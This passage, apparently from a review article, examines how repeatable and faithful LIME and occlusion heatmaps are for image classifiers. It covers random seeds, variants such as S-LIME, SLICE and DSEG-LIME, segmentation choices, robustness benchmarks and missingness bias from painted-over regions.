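The top 20 from each run will almost always contain these ten, plus ten chosen by chance from the 50 irrelevant superpixels. Two runs will share about two of the chance selections, so their lists will have about 12 superpixels in common. About 28 superpixels will appear on at least one list, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.43. The same ten runs can therefore yield 0.9 or 0.43, depending on the measure.

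The number of superpixels also changes the index. If the invented photograph had 40 superpixels, the index would rise to about 0.50, because there would be fewer irrelevant ones to choose from. With 200, it would fall to about 0.36, even if the scores of the ten relevant superpixels stayed the same. In practice, a finer segmentation would also divide those ten into smaller pieces with weaker scores.

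A repeatability figure is therefore hard to interpret without the kernel, the number of superpixels, the number of perturbed images and the exact measure. For the default package, the evidence suggests runs mostly agree about which regions have the strongest scores and disagree about the weaker ones. This is an average pattern, and the standard deviation of 0.080 between photographs shows that some explanations are noticeably less repeatable than others. Rashid and colleagues' flat cases are likely to be among the least repeatable.

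### Why fixing the seed hides the problem

According to its documentation, the LIME package by default uses new random numbers in each run, both for the masks and for the segmentation algorithm, which gets its own random seed. Two default runs may therefore use different superpixels. Tan et al. and Lindl et al. both held the segmentation fixed, so their figures leave out the variation it causes.

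Fixing the random seeds removes the disagreement, because every run then draws the same masks and produces the same picture. Any measure of agreement will give a perfect score, but the standard error is still 2s/√n. If the first run with those seeds ranks the superpixel with a true score of 0.02 above the one with 0.03, every later run will too.

A fixed seed makes published figures reproducible and helps programmers find errors in their code. It can also make a comparison between two classifiers more precise, because both receive the same perturbed images and some of the error in their scores may cancel out. But someone who reruns the published code and gets an identical heatmap learns only that the code works. The researcher could have generated several heatmaps under different seeds and chosen the one that looked most convincing.

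Running LIME with several seeds shows how noisy each coefficient is, because the spread of its values across runs estimates its standard error. Ten runs at the default settings take 10,000 passes through the network. About three of those ten runs would put the two superpixels in the example in the wrong order.

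## Can LIME be made repeatable, and does that make it more accurate?

The simplest way to make LIME more repeatable is to average several runs. In the earlier example, averaging ten runs of 1,000 images each lowers the standard error of a coefficient from 0.013 to 0.004, as a single run of 10,000 images would. Averaging also brings the scores closer to the values they converge to as the number of images grows. Some other methods make LIME repeatable by changing those values, which does not necessarily make it more accurate.

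For a score b and a correct value t, the average squared error over many runs has two parts:

average of (b − t)² = variance of b between runs + (average of b − t)²

Repeatability concerns only the variance. A program that gave every region of the dog photograph a score of 0.19 would be perfectly repeatable without running the classifier. But the face had a LIME coefficient of 0.61, so the program's score for it would be wrong by 0.42 every time. Fixing the random seed likewise provides only what *LIMEtree* (2020) calls "an illusion of stability".

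If t is the value LIME converges to, a score can equal t and still be unfaithful. The formula covers only the error in estimating t, so a remedy that changes t needs separate evidence.

### More images until the ranking settles

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, use a statistical test to choose the number of perturbed copies. They first showed that LIME's explanations can vary between runs, using a table of 569 breast cancer cases with 30 features each. A random forest classified the cases as benign or malignant, and they ran LIME 100 times on one of its predictions. Each run used 1,000 perturbed copies of the case and selected five features with the Lasso. Only three features appeared consistently, and even their order varied.

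The Lasso adds features one at a time, choosing the one most correlated with whatever the surrogate hasn't yet explained. At each step, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates. If their estimated correlations are c₁ and c₂, it accepts the choice only when

c₁ − c₂ > Z_α · √(2v/n)

Here n is the number of perturbed copies, v is the variance that a single copy contributes to the difference, and Z_α is 1.64 for 95% confidence. The factor of 2 accounts for the noise in both runs, since the test is whether a second run would produce the same order.

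If the choice fails, S-LIME multiplies n by (Z_α/Z_p)² and starts again, where Z_p is the value of Z that the current gap would satisfy. If Z_p were only 0.84, n would rise from 1,000 to about 3,800. The superpixels in the earlier example, with true scores of 0.03 and 0.02, would need about 17,000 images to pass. Two equally important features might never pass, so S-LIME caps n.

With a limit of 10,000 copies, S-LIME chose the same first four features in all 20 runs on the breast cancer case. The average Jaccard index for the top five was 0.85, compared with 0.59 for LIME. Zhou and colleagues also explained a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 points in time, which LIME treats as 600 separate features. With a limit of 100,000 copies, S-LIME raised the top-five index from 0.26 to 1.0 for one patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 for another.

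S-LIME doesn't change the values that the scores converge to, so its extra copies reduce the estimation error as well as the disagreement between runs. But Zhou and colleagues tested it only on tables and time series. Students at the University of Amsterdam later extended it to images, according to the code repository *slime*. In a photograph where most superpixels hardly matter, the test would probably often reach its limit, because many of the later choices are between superpixels that matter about equally.

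### Better-placed images

A different approach is to choose the perturbed images more efficiently. GLIME-Binomial, the equal-weight variant of LIME that Tan and colleagues tested, shows each superpixel with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²))

Its scores converge to the same values as LIME's under the Euclidean kernel.

The benefit depends on how uneven LIME's weights were. Under the LIME package's cosine kernel, they are nearly equal, so the benefit is almost zero. The benefit is large under the Euclidean kernel with a width of 1, because GLIME-Binomial hides about 16 of 60 superpixels in each image and weights all the images equally, whereas LIME would give nearly all the weight to the intact photograph.

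At a width of 0.25, where LIME's runs disagreed badly, Tan and colleagues report stable explanations from 200 to 400 images. However, their formula gives a value of p so close to 1 at this width that only about seven in a million draws would hide any of 60 superpixels. In 99% of runs of 2,000 draws, every image would be the intact photograph. Those runs would all fit the surrogate to identical data and return the same explanation, with no information about which regions matter. If the experiments followed the formula, this explains the stability at this width.

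A related version, GLIME-Gauss, adds small random changes to the input instead of hiding superpixels. This keeps the samples much closer to the original input, but the scores then measure something more like the gradient than the effect of removing a region.

For each image, the stratified sampling of Rashid and colleagues draws a number q between 0 and 1 and shows each superpixel with probability q. With k superpixels, every number of visible superpixels from 0 to k becomes equally likely. To keep the scores converging to LIME's usual values, they multiply the weight of an image with i visible superpixels by

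(k + 1) · C(k, i) / 2^k

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i superpixels from k. With 100 superpixels, this factor is about 8 for an image that shows 50 and about 0.00002 for one that shows 25. The correction therefore takes away almost all the influence of the images that the new sampling adds. Of 1,000 images, the effective sample size is only about 175, so the standard error should be more than twice as large as with ordinary coin tosses.

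Rashid and colleagues nevertheless found that their method gave clearer heatmaps and a higher average R². Neither improvement is good evidence of accuracy. With so few effective images, the surrogate can fit noise. For 50 superpixels, pure noise would produce an R² of about 0.2, compared with 0.05 under ordinary sampling, and for 200 superpixels there are more coefficients than effective images. The heatmaps may be clearer partly because the correction also gives the intact image almost no weight. Under ordinary sampling, when most other outputs are close to zero, the intact image's high output raises all the coefficients by about the same amount and makes the map look flat.

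The 2016 paper's sampling also spreads the number of visible superpixels evenly, but without such a correction. Lightly masked images therefore keep their influence, and the scores converge to different values from the package's.

### Removing the draws, adding a prior or tuning the kernel

DLIME, which Zafar and Khan proposed in 2019, uses training data instead of random samples. It groups the data into clusters, finds the cluster nearest to the case being explained and fits the linear model to that cluster's members. Repeated runs give identical results because the training data don't change. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) point out in *OptiLIME* that the approximation may be poor where the training data are sparse, and Zhou and colleagues add that the user needs access to those data. The method suits tables, where every case has the same columns, but photographs don't share superpixels,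 so there is no equivalent cluster of ready-made masks for a given photograph.

BayLIME, published by Zhao and colleagues in 2021, combines LIME's estimates from perturbed images with prior knowledge, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. Suppose a superpixel has a true score of 0.02 and LIME's standard error is 0.013. If a prior gives it 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the combined score will vary between runs by only about 0.005, but it will centre on 0.039 because the prior pulls every run towards the same wrong value. A good prior would reduce both the variation and the bias, but users would first have to know that it is good. One published choice of prior is a Grad-CAM heatmap, but the method is then no longer model-agnostic.

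Visani and colleagues instead adjust the kernel width. On a curve with one input variable, they found that a wider kernel made LIME's coefficients more repeatable but lowered R², because a straight line fits a long stretch of a curve less well than a short one. Their method, OptiLIME, searches for the widest kernel that still reaches an R² chosen by the user. They also argue that the ridge penalty only distorts the fit, because a model's outputs contain no measurement noise, and that it distorts the fit most when the kernel is narrow.

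Visani and colleagues measured repeatability with two indices that Visani and others had developed earlier. The Variables Stability Index checks whether repeated runs select the same features, and the Coefficients Stability Index checks whether each feature's coefficients are statistically equal across runs. Both range from 0 to 1. They applied these indices, with a target R² of 0.9, to explanations of predicted risk of death, using a table with 79 features for 14,407 people.

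The OptiLIME paper includes no tests on images. The trade-off may differ there, because narrowing the kernel doesn't add any images close to the original. It may also be impossible to reach an R² of 0.9, as it was for the "and" classifier.

### SLICE: discard the regions that change sign

In 2024, Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, in *SLICE*, focused on two kinds of disagreement between LIME runs on photographs. A superpixel may count for the predicted class in one run and against it in another, or its rank may change. They suspected that LIME's perturbed images were partly to blame for being too far from the original. Their method has four steps:

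1. Replace hidden superpixels with a slightly blurred version of the original, and run the network on random combinations.
2. Resample the results 10,000 times with replacement, a technique known as bootstrapping, and fit a ridge regression to each resample.
3. For each superpixel, estimate the probability p that its coefficient is positive, and calculate the sign entropy, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).
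4. Remove every superpixel with an entropy above zero and repeat, for up to ten rounds, until the remaining signs are stable.

The entropy is 1 when both signs are equally likely and 0 when the sign never changes. A score has to be roughly four standard errors from zero for 10,000 coefficients to have the same sign. At a standard error of 0.013, that excludes most superpixels with scores below about 0.05, including the two with true scores of 0.03 and 0.02.

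Leaving out scores that might be noise is reasonable, but a discarded superpixel may still matter. If a shape detector depends on ten superpixels together, the true score of each is so small that a test this strict would discard all ten unless the sample were enormous.

The blur changes more than the noise. Bora and colleagues use a filter of 5 by 5 pixels. For each pair of image and network, they choose the blur strength that gives the highest adjusted R², which penalises R² for the number of superpixels. Their example compares blurs with standard deviations from 0.1 to 1 pixel. At 1 pixel, a dog's face is still easy to recognise, and at 0.1 the picture is practically unchanged.

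A slight blur removes only fine detail, so SLICE's scores mostly measure the network's sensitivity to the sharpness of a region. A network might classify the dog by its overall shape and barely respond to the blur. Choosing the blur by R² probably makes this problem worse by favoring slight blurs, because almost any smooth model looks linear when the changes are small enough.

Bora and colleagues tested SLICE on InceptionV3 and ResNet50, with 50 photographs from each of two datasets, Oxford-IIIT Pets and Pascal VOC 2007. They ran every method 20 times on each photograph and calculated

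consistency = (1 − average sign entropy) × average rank similarity

SLICE scored much higher than LIME and than BayLIME with a Grad-CAM prior, and the differences were statistically significant. Its blur alone scored only slightly below the full method, while its other component, removing superpixels, gave a smaller improvement over LIME when tested without the blur.

Several choices in this comparison favour SLICE. One is the use of sign entropy to measure consistency, since SLICE also uses it to discard superpixels. In the earlier example where only the dog's face matters, LIME would rank the face first in every run, but the signs of the other 59 superpixels would vary at random and bring its consistency close to zero. SLICE could discard those 59, also rank the face first, and score 1.

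The rank similarity also depends almost entirely on which superpixel ranks first. Bora and colleagues set its persistence parameter to 0.2, which gives 80% of the weight to whether two runs agree on the top superpixel. Two rankings that share only their top superpixel score about 0.89. If two rankings are identical except that the top two superpixels are swapped, they score 0.2.

Bora and colleagues also re-implemented LIME for their baseline rather than using the standard package. Their version set all the pixels in hidden superpixels to zero instead of the mean colour. In their example, zeros made the network's output vary more than any of the blurs did, so part of SLICE's advantage may come from the baseline's use of zeros.

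SLICE took 88.9 seconds per image on InceptionV3, compared with 19.5 for LIME. If LIME ran for as long as SLICE, it could process about 4.6 times as many perturbed images, which would roughly halve its standard error without changing what the scores measure.

Bora and colleagues also concluded that SLICE was significantly more faithful than LIME. They hid or restored superpixels in order of importance and recorded how the predicted probability changed, but they hid them with SLICE's own blur. This favours scores fitted to that blur, and the test can't show which method better identifies the regions the network depends on. SLICE's median advantage in the average change was also only between 0.001 and 0.01.

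### What the replication found

Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'*, repeated the comparison and added photographs from a third dataset, MS COCO. They confirmed that SLICE was more consistent than LIME but disputed that it was more faithful. LIME's explanations often overlapped better with the outlines of the objects. They also introduced a variant of the hiding test to make the comparison fairer.

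The result for overlap is hard to interpret because SLICE may be highlighting regions that the network doesn't use, or it may be correctly showing that the network relies partly on the background. Like the skin-lesion metric discussed earlier, overlap measures plausibility unless researchers have independent evidence that the network uses only the object. Tan and colleagues' test has the same limitation, because its ten participants rated how well explanations of correct predictions matched their intuition. They gave GLIME 3.37 out of 5 and LIME 2.96.

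The replication shows that SLICE's gain in consistency doesn't automatically improve its scores on other measures, even one that favors explanations highlighting the regions people expect. It doesn't show that LIME is more faithful than SLICE.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also proposed GRID-LIME, which replaces superpixels with a regular grid. They report that it was more stable than LIME and remained computationally efficient. A fixed grid removes any randomness in the segmentation, and if its cells are large, their scores should also be larger relative to the noise. But a grid with only one cell would give almost the same score in every run and would not show which part of the image the evidence is in.

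### Newer variants and the evidence for them

*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) also changes the regions, using large pre-trained segmentation models to divide photographs into parts that people recognise. This may make an explanation easier to read, but a network need not divide the picture in the same way. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares several segmentations, including grids, on scanned documents. It measures stability across runs, the effect of the highlighted regions on the classifier and the fit of the surrogate separately, so readers can see when a gain in one comes with a loss in another.

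*ABLE* (2025) changes the samples instead. It adds a little noise to the case, then runs adversarial attacks, which search for the smallest change that alters a model's answer. The attacks produce pairs of points on opposite sides of the decision boundary, and a linear model fitted to these pairs approximates the boundary. The paper reports higher stability and local fit with three network designs, but all six datasets were tables rather than images. The coefficients also describe what separates one answer from another, not the effect of hiding part of an image.

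The evidence for these variants is difficult to compare. In a 2025 survey, Knab and colleagues found that about half of the LIME variants they reviewed had no public code. Researchers who did compare their method with an earlier variant often chose S-LIME or BayLIME because the code was available. S-LIME is an awkward baseline for image methods because its original tests included no images.

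## How much do the maps change with the settings or a slightly different image?

LIME's random error shrinks to almost nothing with enough perturbed images, and an occlusion map has no random error. The maps can still change if a user chooses a different patch size or number of superpixels, or if the photograph changes slightly.

### Patch size and stride

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) showed how patch size affects occlusion maps, using a picture where the right answer is obvious. They placed a tennis ball on a 224-by-224-pixel black background and made maps with patches 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels wide. When the ball was 84 pixels across, the three smallest patches gave blank maps. Even a 29-pixel patch hides at most 15% of such a ball, leaving plenty for the network to recognise. When the ball was 19 pixels across, the highlighted square grew with the patch until it was much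 larger than the ball.

The growth occurs because a wider patch overlaps an object at more positions. In each direction, a patch of width p completely hides an object of width b at p − b + 1 positions and touches it at p + b − 1. For the small ball and the largest patch, these ranges are 35 and 71 pixels wide. Bansal and colleagues also stretched each map to the full size of the image, although the centre of a 53-pixel patch never comes within 26 pixels of the edge. The stretching enlarges the marks by nearly 30% and moves those near the border outwards by more than 20 pixels. Padding the image before sliding the patch avoids this.

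A blank occlusion map shows only that no single patch of the size used mattered. In one of the photographs tested, of a white fence, even the 53-pixel patch barely changed the output. But a large patch merges the effects of neighbouring parts of the image. Users rarely know in advance how large the evidence is, so it makes sense to try several patch sizes.

Bansal and colleagues used 1,735 ImageNet photographs to compare maps made with a 29-pixel patch to maps made with the other four sizes. They measured structural similarity, which compares local patterns in two pictures and equals 1 when the pictures are identical. It averaged 0.82 for ResNet-50 and 0.62 for GoogLeNet, another convolutional network. When the patch changed from 53 pixels to 52 or 54, the similarity was 0.96 and 0.92. However, even this one-pixel change often altered how well a map located the main object, probably because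 the usual location test is pass or fail for each image.

They kept the stride at 3 pixels throughout, so their results don't show its effect, but one can work it out. A patch p pixels wide, moved s pixels at a time, is certain to hide an object completely at some position only if the object is no wider than p − s + 1 pixels. For a 32-pixel patch, that limit is 25 pixels with a stride of 8 and 1 pixel with a stride of 32. With the larger stride, a dog's nose 20 pixels wide might lie half under one patch position and half under the next, and the network might recognise the dog both times.

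### The choice of superpixels

In LIME, the segmentation limits the possible answers, since no number of extra perturbed images can make LIME highlight half a superpixel.

Bansal and colleagues found that the standard deviation of LIME's insertion score was 130.5 times as large when they changed the number of superpixels as when they changed the random seed. The insertion score measures how quickly the classifier's output rises as one restores an image's pixels in order of importance. The ratio exaggerates the difference for a single explanation because they averaged the scores over all 1,735 photographs before comparing settings, which cancels most of the random error. For one photograph, changing the seed gave a standard deviation of about 0.043. If the errors are independent, averaging reduces this to 0.001, so changing the number of superpixels gives a standard deviation of about 0.14,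 roughly three times the effect of the seed on one photograph.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested more than 300 combinations of segmentation, masks and scoring formula on three convolutional networks. They concluded that the segmentation, fading the masks at their edges and scoring each pixel separately all mattered more than the formula. With thousands of random masks, LIME, SHAP, RISE and a fourth formula all scored between 24.0 and 25.8 on their measure of faithfulness.

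Some of this agreement was inevitable, because they fitted LIME without weights, which makes its rankings match those of RISE once there are enough masks. The formula mattered when there were few masks. With 50, LIME scored 6.8 and RISE 16.0, probably because LIME had to estimate 49 scores and an intercept from 50 outputs.

### Segments that follow objects

In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab and colleagues replaced quickshift with Segment Anything, a large network trained to outline objects. Their method, DSEG-LIME, discards segments smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, where a car's doors, for example, are below the car. It uses the top level of the tree and assigns leftover pixels to the nearest segment. LIME then runs as usual, and a user can request another round that divides the most important segments into their parts.

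The experiment covered the predictions of EfficientNetB4, a convolutional network, for 100 ImageNet photographs. Four conventional segmentation algorithms were adjusted to produce about as many segments as DSEG-LIME, an average of only 21, to separate the effect of the segments' shape from that of their number.

Hiding the segments that DSEG-LIME highlighted changed the prediction for 72 photographs, compared with 33 for quickshift and between 39 and 44 for the other three algorithms. DSEG-LIME appears to have highlighted more of each picture, about 17% compared with quickshift's 12%, which would make it easier to change the prediction. But area can't explain the whole difference, because SLIC, a common alternative to quickshift, highlighted 15% and changed only 39 predictions. DSEG-LIME had little or no advantage when the network received only the highlighted segments. The prediction stayed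 the same for 77 photographs, compared with 68 for quickshift and 79 for the best of the other algorithms.

Over 16 runs, the coefficients had an average standard deviation of 0.010 with DSEG-LIME and 0.011 or 0.012 with the others, so following the outlines of objects did little to reduce random error when the number of segments was about the same. It also loses detail, since a segment containing a whole dog cannot show that the network was responding to its collar.

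### Scanned documents

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* tests ways of segmenting pages where the evidence may be a few characters of text. It uses quickshift, SLIC, regular grids and the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text, and paints hidden regions black. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on 320,000 scans in 16 categories from the RVL-CDIP collection. The study explains the classifier's predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, three classes it often confused.

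In the table, agreement is the average rank correlation between runs. Insertion and deletion are the classifier's average output as regions are restored or hidden, respectively, in order of importance, so a good explanation has high insertion and low deletion.

| Segmentation | Agreement between runs | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
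| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes and one background region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The paper attributes the better results to regions that match the structure of a document, but the number of regions seems to matter more for repeatability. The 4 × 4 grid, which ignores the text, was the most repeatable, and the text boxes became less repeatable than SLIC when a fine grid was added to them.

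The insertion and deletion scores are also hard to compare across rows. When the text boxes are the only regions, LIME apparently never hides the background, so the insertion test starts from a page that still shows its layout. Making the background its own region lowered the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18 with the same text boxes.

Earlier research had found that classifiers trained on RVL-CDIP often rely on a shortcut, the identification codes printed on the pages. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. For those 15, LIME with SLIC placed the code among the top five superpixels only 5 times, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39, so an analyst looking at the SLIC maps would probably have missed the shortcut.

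This comparison includes only cases where text boxes ranked the code first, so it can't reveal cases where only SLIC did. The study also doesn't report covering the code alone in those 15 documents. Doing so would take one extra run per document and show directly whether the prediction depended on the code.

### A slightly different image

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured robustness as the largest change in an explanation relative to the change in the image:

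L(x) = max over x′ near x of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here e(x) is the list of scores for image x, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. If an image changes by 0.1 and its scores by 0.5, the ratio is 5. A search program looked for the x′ with the largest ratio among images in which no pixel differed from the original by more than 0.1.

They applied the measure to a small convolutional network and 100 handwritten digits. Every method they tested was sensitive to small changes, especially LIME. In one example, random noise barely changed the predicted probability, but the LIME and occlusion maps changed greatly. The search was so slow for full-sized photographs that they ran it on only a few.

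The ranking of methods is less secure than the general finding. Doubling all of a method's scores doubles L, so a high value may partly reflect the scale of the scores. LIME's random masks can also inflate L, because two runs differ even on the same image and the formula divides that difference by a very small number. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't mention fixing the random seed. But they allowed only 40 search steps for LIME and 200 for most other methods, which probably understates LIME's worst case.

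### The FASS benchmark

Much larger changes are common in practice, such as a tilted camera or a compressed file. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) tested five such changes on about 70,000 images and four networks: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel sideways shift, a 50% increase in brightness, added noise and heavy compression. Their benchmark, FASS, compares the maps for the original and altered images only if the network's most probable class is the same for both.

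They report that without this filter, up to 99% of the pairs would have involved different predictions. Losses near that level came from shifting, brightening and compression on CIFAR-10 and COCO, where the networks were poorly suited to the task. The CIFAR-10 images were only 32 pixels wide before enlargement, and for COCO the researchers replaced each network's final layer without retraining it. On ImageNet, 63% of pairs kept their prediction on average. The published rates are inconsistent, however, because the highest rates listed for the five changes average only 41%, which is incompatible with 63% for ImageNet.

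The filter is sensible, since there is no reason to expect explanations for "dog" and "ball" to match. But it is lenient, because a pair passes even if the probability of "dog" falls from 0.95 to 0.40.

For the pairs that passed, FASS averages three measures: structural similarity, rank correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the overlap between the 100 highest values in each map. The table shows the ImageNet results, with the rank correlation converted back to its usual scale, where 0 means no relationship.

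| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | Top-100 overlap | FASS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Grad-CAM ranked first for every network and dataset. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that its coarse maps absorb small changes, and a simple calculation supports this. A 15-degree rotation moves a point 80 pixels from the centre by about 21 pixels. That is less than the width of a Grad-CAM cell (32 pixels) but about the width of a LIME superpixel when the image is divided into 100.

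The benchmark doesn't appear to rotate the second map back before comparing it with the first. A map that correctly highlighted a dog's face in its new position would therefore lose points, while a program that drew the same blob in the middle of every map would score a perfect 1. This weakens the finding that rotation and shifting disturb explanations more than changes in brightness or noise (average scores of 0.50 and 0.56, excluding LIME).

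LIME has further disadvantages in this benchmark. A typical superpixel covers about 500 pixels in three colours, so about 1,500 of the map's values are equal and the choice of the 100 highest is arbitrary. The benchmark also doesn't compare two LIME runs on the same image, so LIME's score of 0.33 combines the effects of random error, new superpixel boundaries and any change in the network's behaviour.

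### Is the explainer or the network at fault?

A map that changes when the image changes slightly may be correct. In the earlier example, brightening the photograph of the dog moved the highest score from the face to the lawn but left the probability of "dog" at 0.90. If covering the face in the brighter copy lowers that probability only to 0.88, while covering the lawn lowers it to 0.35, the network now depends more on the lawn, and an occlusion map that still gave the face the highest score would be wrong.

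An occlusion score is a difference between two outputs, and a LIME coefficient is roughly a difference between two averages of outputs. If the regions and masks are the same, sampling noise is negligible, and no output changes by more than δ between matching pairs of images, neither score can change by more than 2δ. A larger change means that the network's output changed by more than δ for at least one pair. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a related result for a version of LIME that adds noise instead of hiding superpixels. It limits how fast the explanations can change with the input, and the limit is higher for models with steeper outputs.

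Experiments also suggest that some of the sensitivity comes from the network. Bansal and colleagues added noise to images and found that gradient maps were far more consistent for networks trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading pixel changes than for ordinary networks. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports that retraining a vision transformer to give consistent attributions under geometric changes raised its stability score from 0.14 to 0.27 and slightly reduced its accuracy.

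The stability of a network's maps depends on the explanation method too. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compared heatmaps for chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning three networks, using only images that all three classified correctly both times. InceptionV3 had the most stable maps with one relative of Grad-CAM, but DenseNet201 did with another. The study didn't test LIME or occlusion, but its results show why a network's stability score means little unless the method is named.

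A controlled test could separate the causes in LIME's case:

1. Run LIME on the original image with several seeds to measure the random error.
2. Transfer the same superpixels and masks to the altered image, rotating them if the image was rotated, and rotate the resulting map back.
3. Compare the network's outputs on each matching pair of perturbed images. If they agree but the maps differ by more than the random error, LIME is at fault. If the outputs differ, the network has responded differently.
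4. Segment the altered image afresh and run LIME again. Any additional change comes from the new superpixels.

For occlusion, only the steps that match the regions and compare the outputs are needed, with the patch in corresponding positions.

Another control is to use a model whose correct attributions can be calculated. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) did this with two simple kinds of classifier for tabular data, logistic regression and naive Bayes. Of the three explanation methods it compared, LIME appeared the least robust, but its scores were the closest to the correct ones.

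## What does the network respond to when part of an image is replaced?

A score from LIME or an occlusion map can be free of random error and still reflect the paint more than the region underneath. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A score is a difference between outputs of the network.
2. At least one of those outputs comes from an image with some regions painted over.
3. Such an image is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the images the network learned from, so the output may say little about the network's normal behaviour.
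4. The score therefore mixes the effect of losing the region with a reaction to the paint.

The first two steps follow from how the methods work. Each value in an occlusion map comes from comparing two images, only one of which has a replaced part. LIME uses many images, and nearly all of them have replaced parts, including those that leave the superpixel in question visible.

To separate the two effects in the last step, one needs a third number. In the earlier example, a grey square over the dog's face lowered the probability of "dog" from 0.90 to 0.30. Suppose that the average probability, over everything that might plausibly appear in that spot, is 0.50. Then

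0.90 − 0.30 = (0.90 − 0.50) + (0.50 − 0.30)

The first bracket measures what the face contributed, and the second measures the network's response to the grey square. The occlusion map records only their sum, 0.60.

The network's reaction to the replacement pixels doesn't always spoil the map. If the grey square lowered the network's output by 0.20 wherever it lay, every occlusion score would be 0.20 too high and the ranking would stay the same. In LIME, a reaction of the same size in every perturbed image would cancel out when the average output with a segment hidden is subtracted from the average with it visible. The objection matters when the reaction depends on where the replacement pixels are, or is strong enough to obscure everything else.

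### Are the painted images unusual?

Akhavan Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, tested the third step statistically. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the difference between two sets of samples by the function whose average differs most between them. It is zero only if both sets come from the same distribution. For 188 ImageNet photographs, they compared LIME's perturbed images with random photographs of the class that the network had predicted. The test found a difference between the two sets of images every time with five or more perturbed images, and between the network's outputs on them every time with as few as two.

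These results are weaker than they look. The comparison set consists of other photographs, so unpainted copies of one photograph, each cropped slightly differently, would probably fail the same test. The outputs would also differ if LIME worked perfectly, because hiding half of a dog should make "dog" less likely. The published discrepancy rises from 0.64 with 5 perturbed images to 65.32 with 500, but dividing each figure by the number of images gives about 0.13 throughout, so the statistic probably includes the sample size as a factor.

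A photograph covered in flat patches is obviously unusual, but it is harder to tell whether the network handles it badly.

### Jigsaw puzzles and mazes

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, tested a ResNet-50 network on LIME's perturbed images. They used 200 photographs and 500 perturbed copies of each, with some superpixels hidden in grey. The network labelled about 20.5% of the 100,000 copies "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). If the labels had been spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, those three would have made up 0.3%. When an image generator filled in the hidden regions instead, the labels were spread almost evenly.

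The label "jigsaw puzzle" fairly describes a picture broken up by grey patches, but it doesn't describe what remains of the photograph. In one example of how this can affect a score, the network gave the correct class a probability of 0.832 for a photograph of a freight car. The probability fell to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 in one of LIME's perturbed images, where grey covered the background but the car was still visible. For a photograph of a kuvasz, a white dog, the probability of the correct class was close to zero whichever superpixels LIME hid, and the resulting heatmaps looked random.

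Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this problem "missingness bias" in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* and studied it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 16-by-16-pixel patches and blacked out more and more of them. The predictions of a ResNet-50 drifted towards a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. The predictions also changed quickly when the patches that seemed least relevant were blacked out first, which is hard to explain as a loss of evidence.

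The comparison network was a vision transformer of similar size. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and converts each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so one can remove a patch by leaving out its token instead of painting over its pixels. A convolutional network doesn't allow this, because its filters slide over a complete grid of pixels. With half the patches removed, the transformer still spread its predictions almost evenly over the classes. In one example, the ResNet labelled masked pictures of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", while the transformer labelled them "flatworm" or "sea slug".

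This comparison changes both the network and the method of removal. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues also blacked out pixels for the transformer. It was still much less biased than the ResNet, though dropping tokens worked better. A good part of the difference therefore comes from the type of network. But blacked-out pixels can still mislead a transformer. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labelled "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed the label to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible.

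Jain and colleagues also ran LIME on the same photographs with eight different fill colours and compared the highest-ranked patches for each pair of colours. For the ResNet, the explanations agreed hardly more than random ones. This probably overstates the disagreement in practice, because they set red, green and blue each to zero or the maximum, which gives colours such as pure magenta and bright yellow but no grey. Some of the disagreement may also come from LIME's random masks, since the paper reports no comparison that changed only the masks.

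### Is a single grey square as bad?

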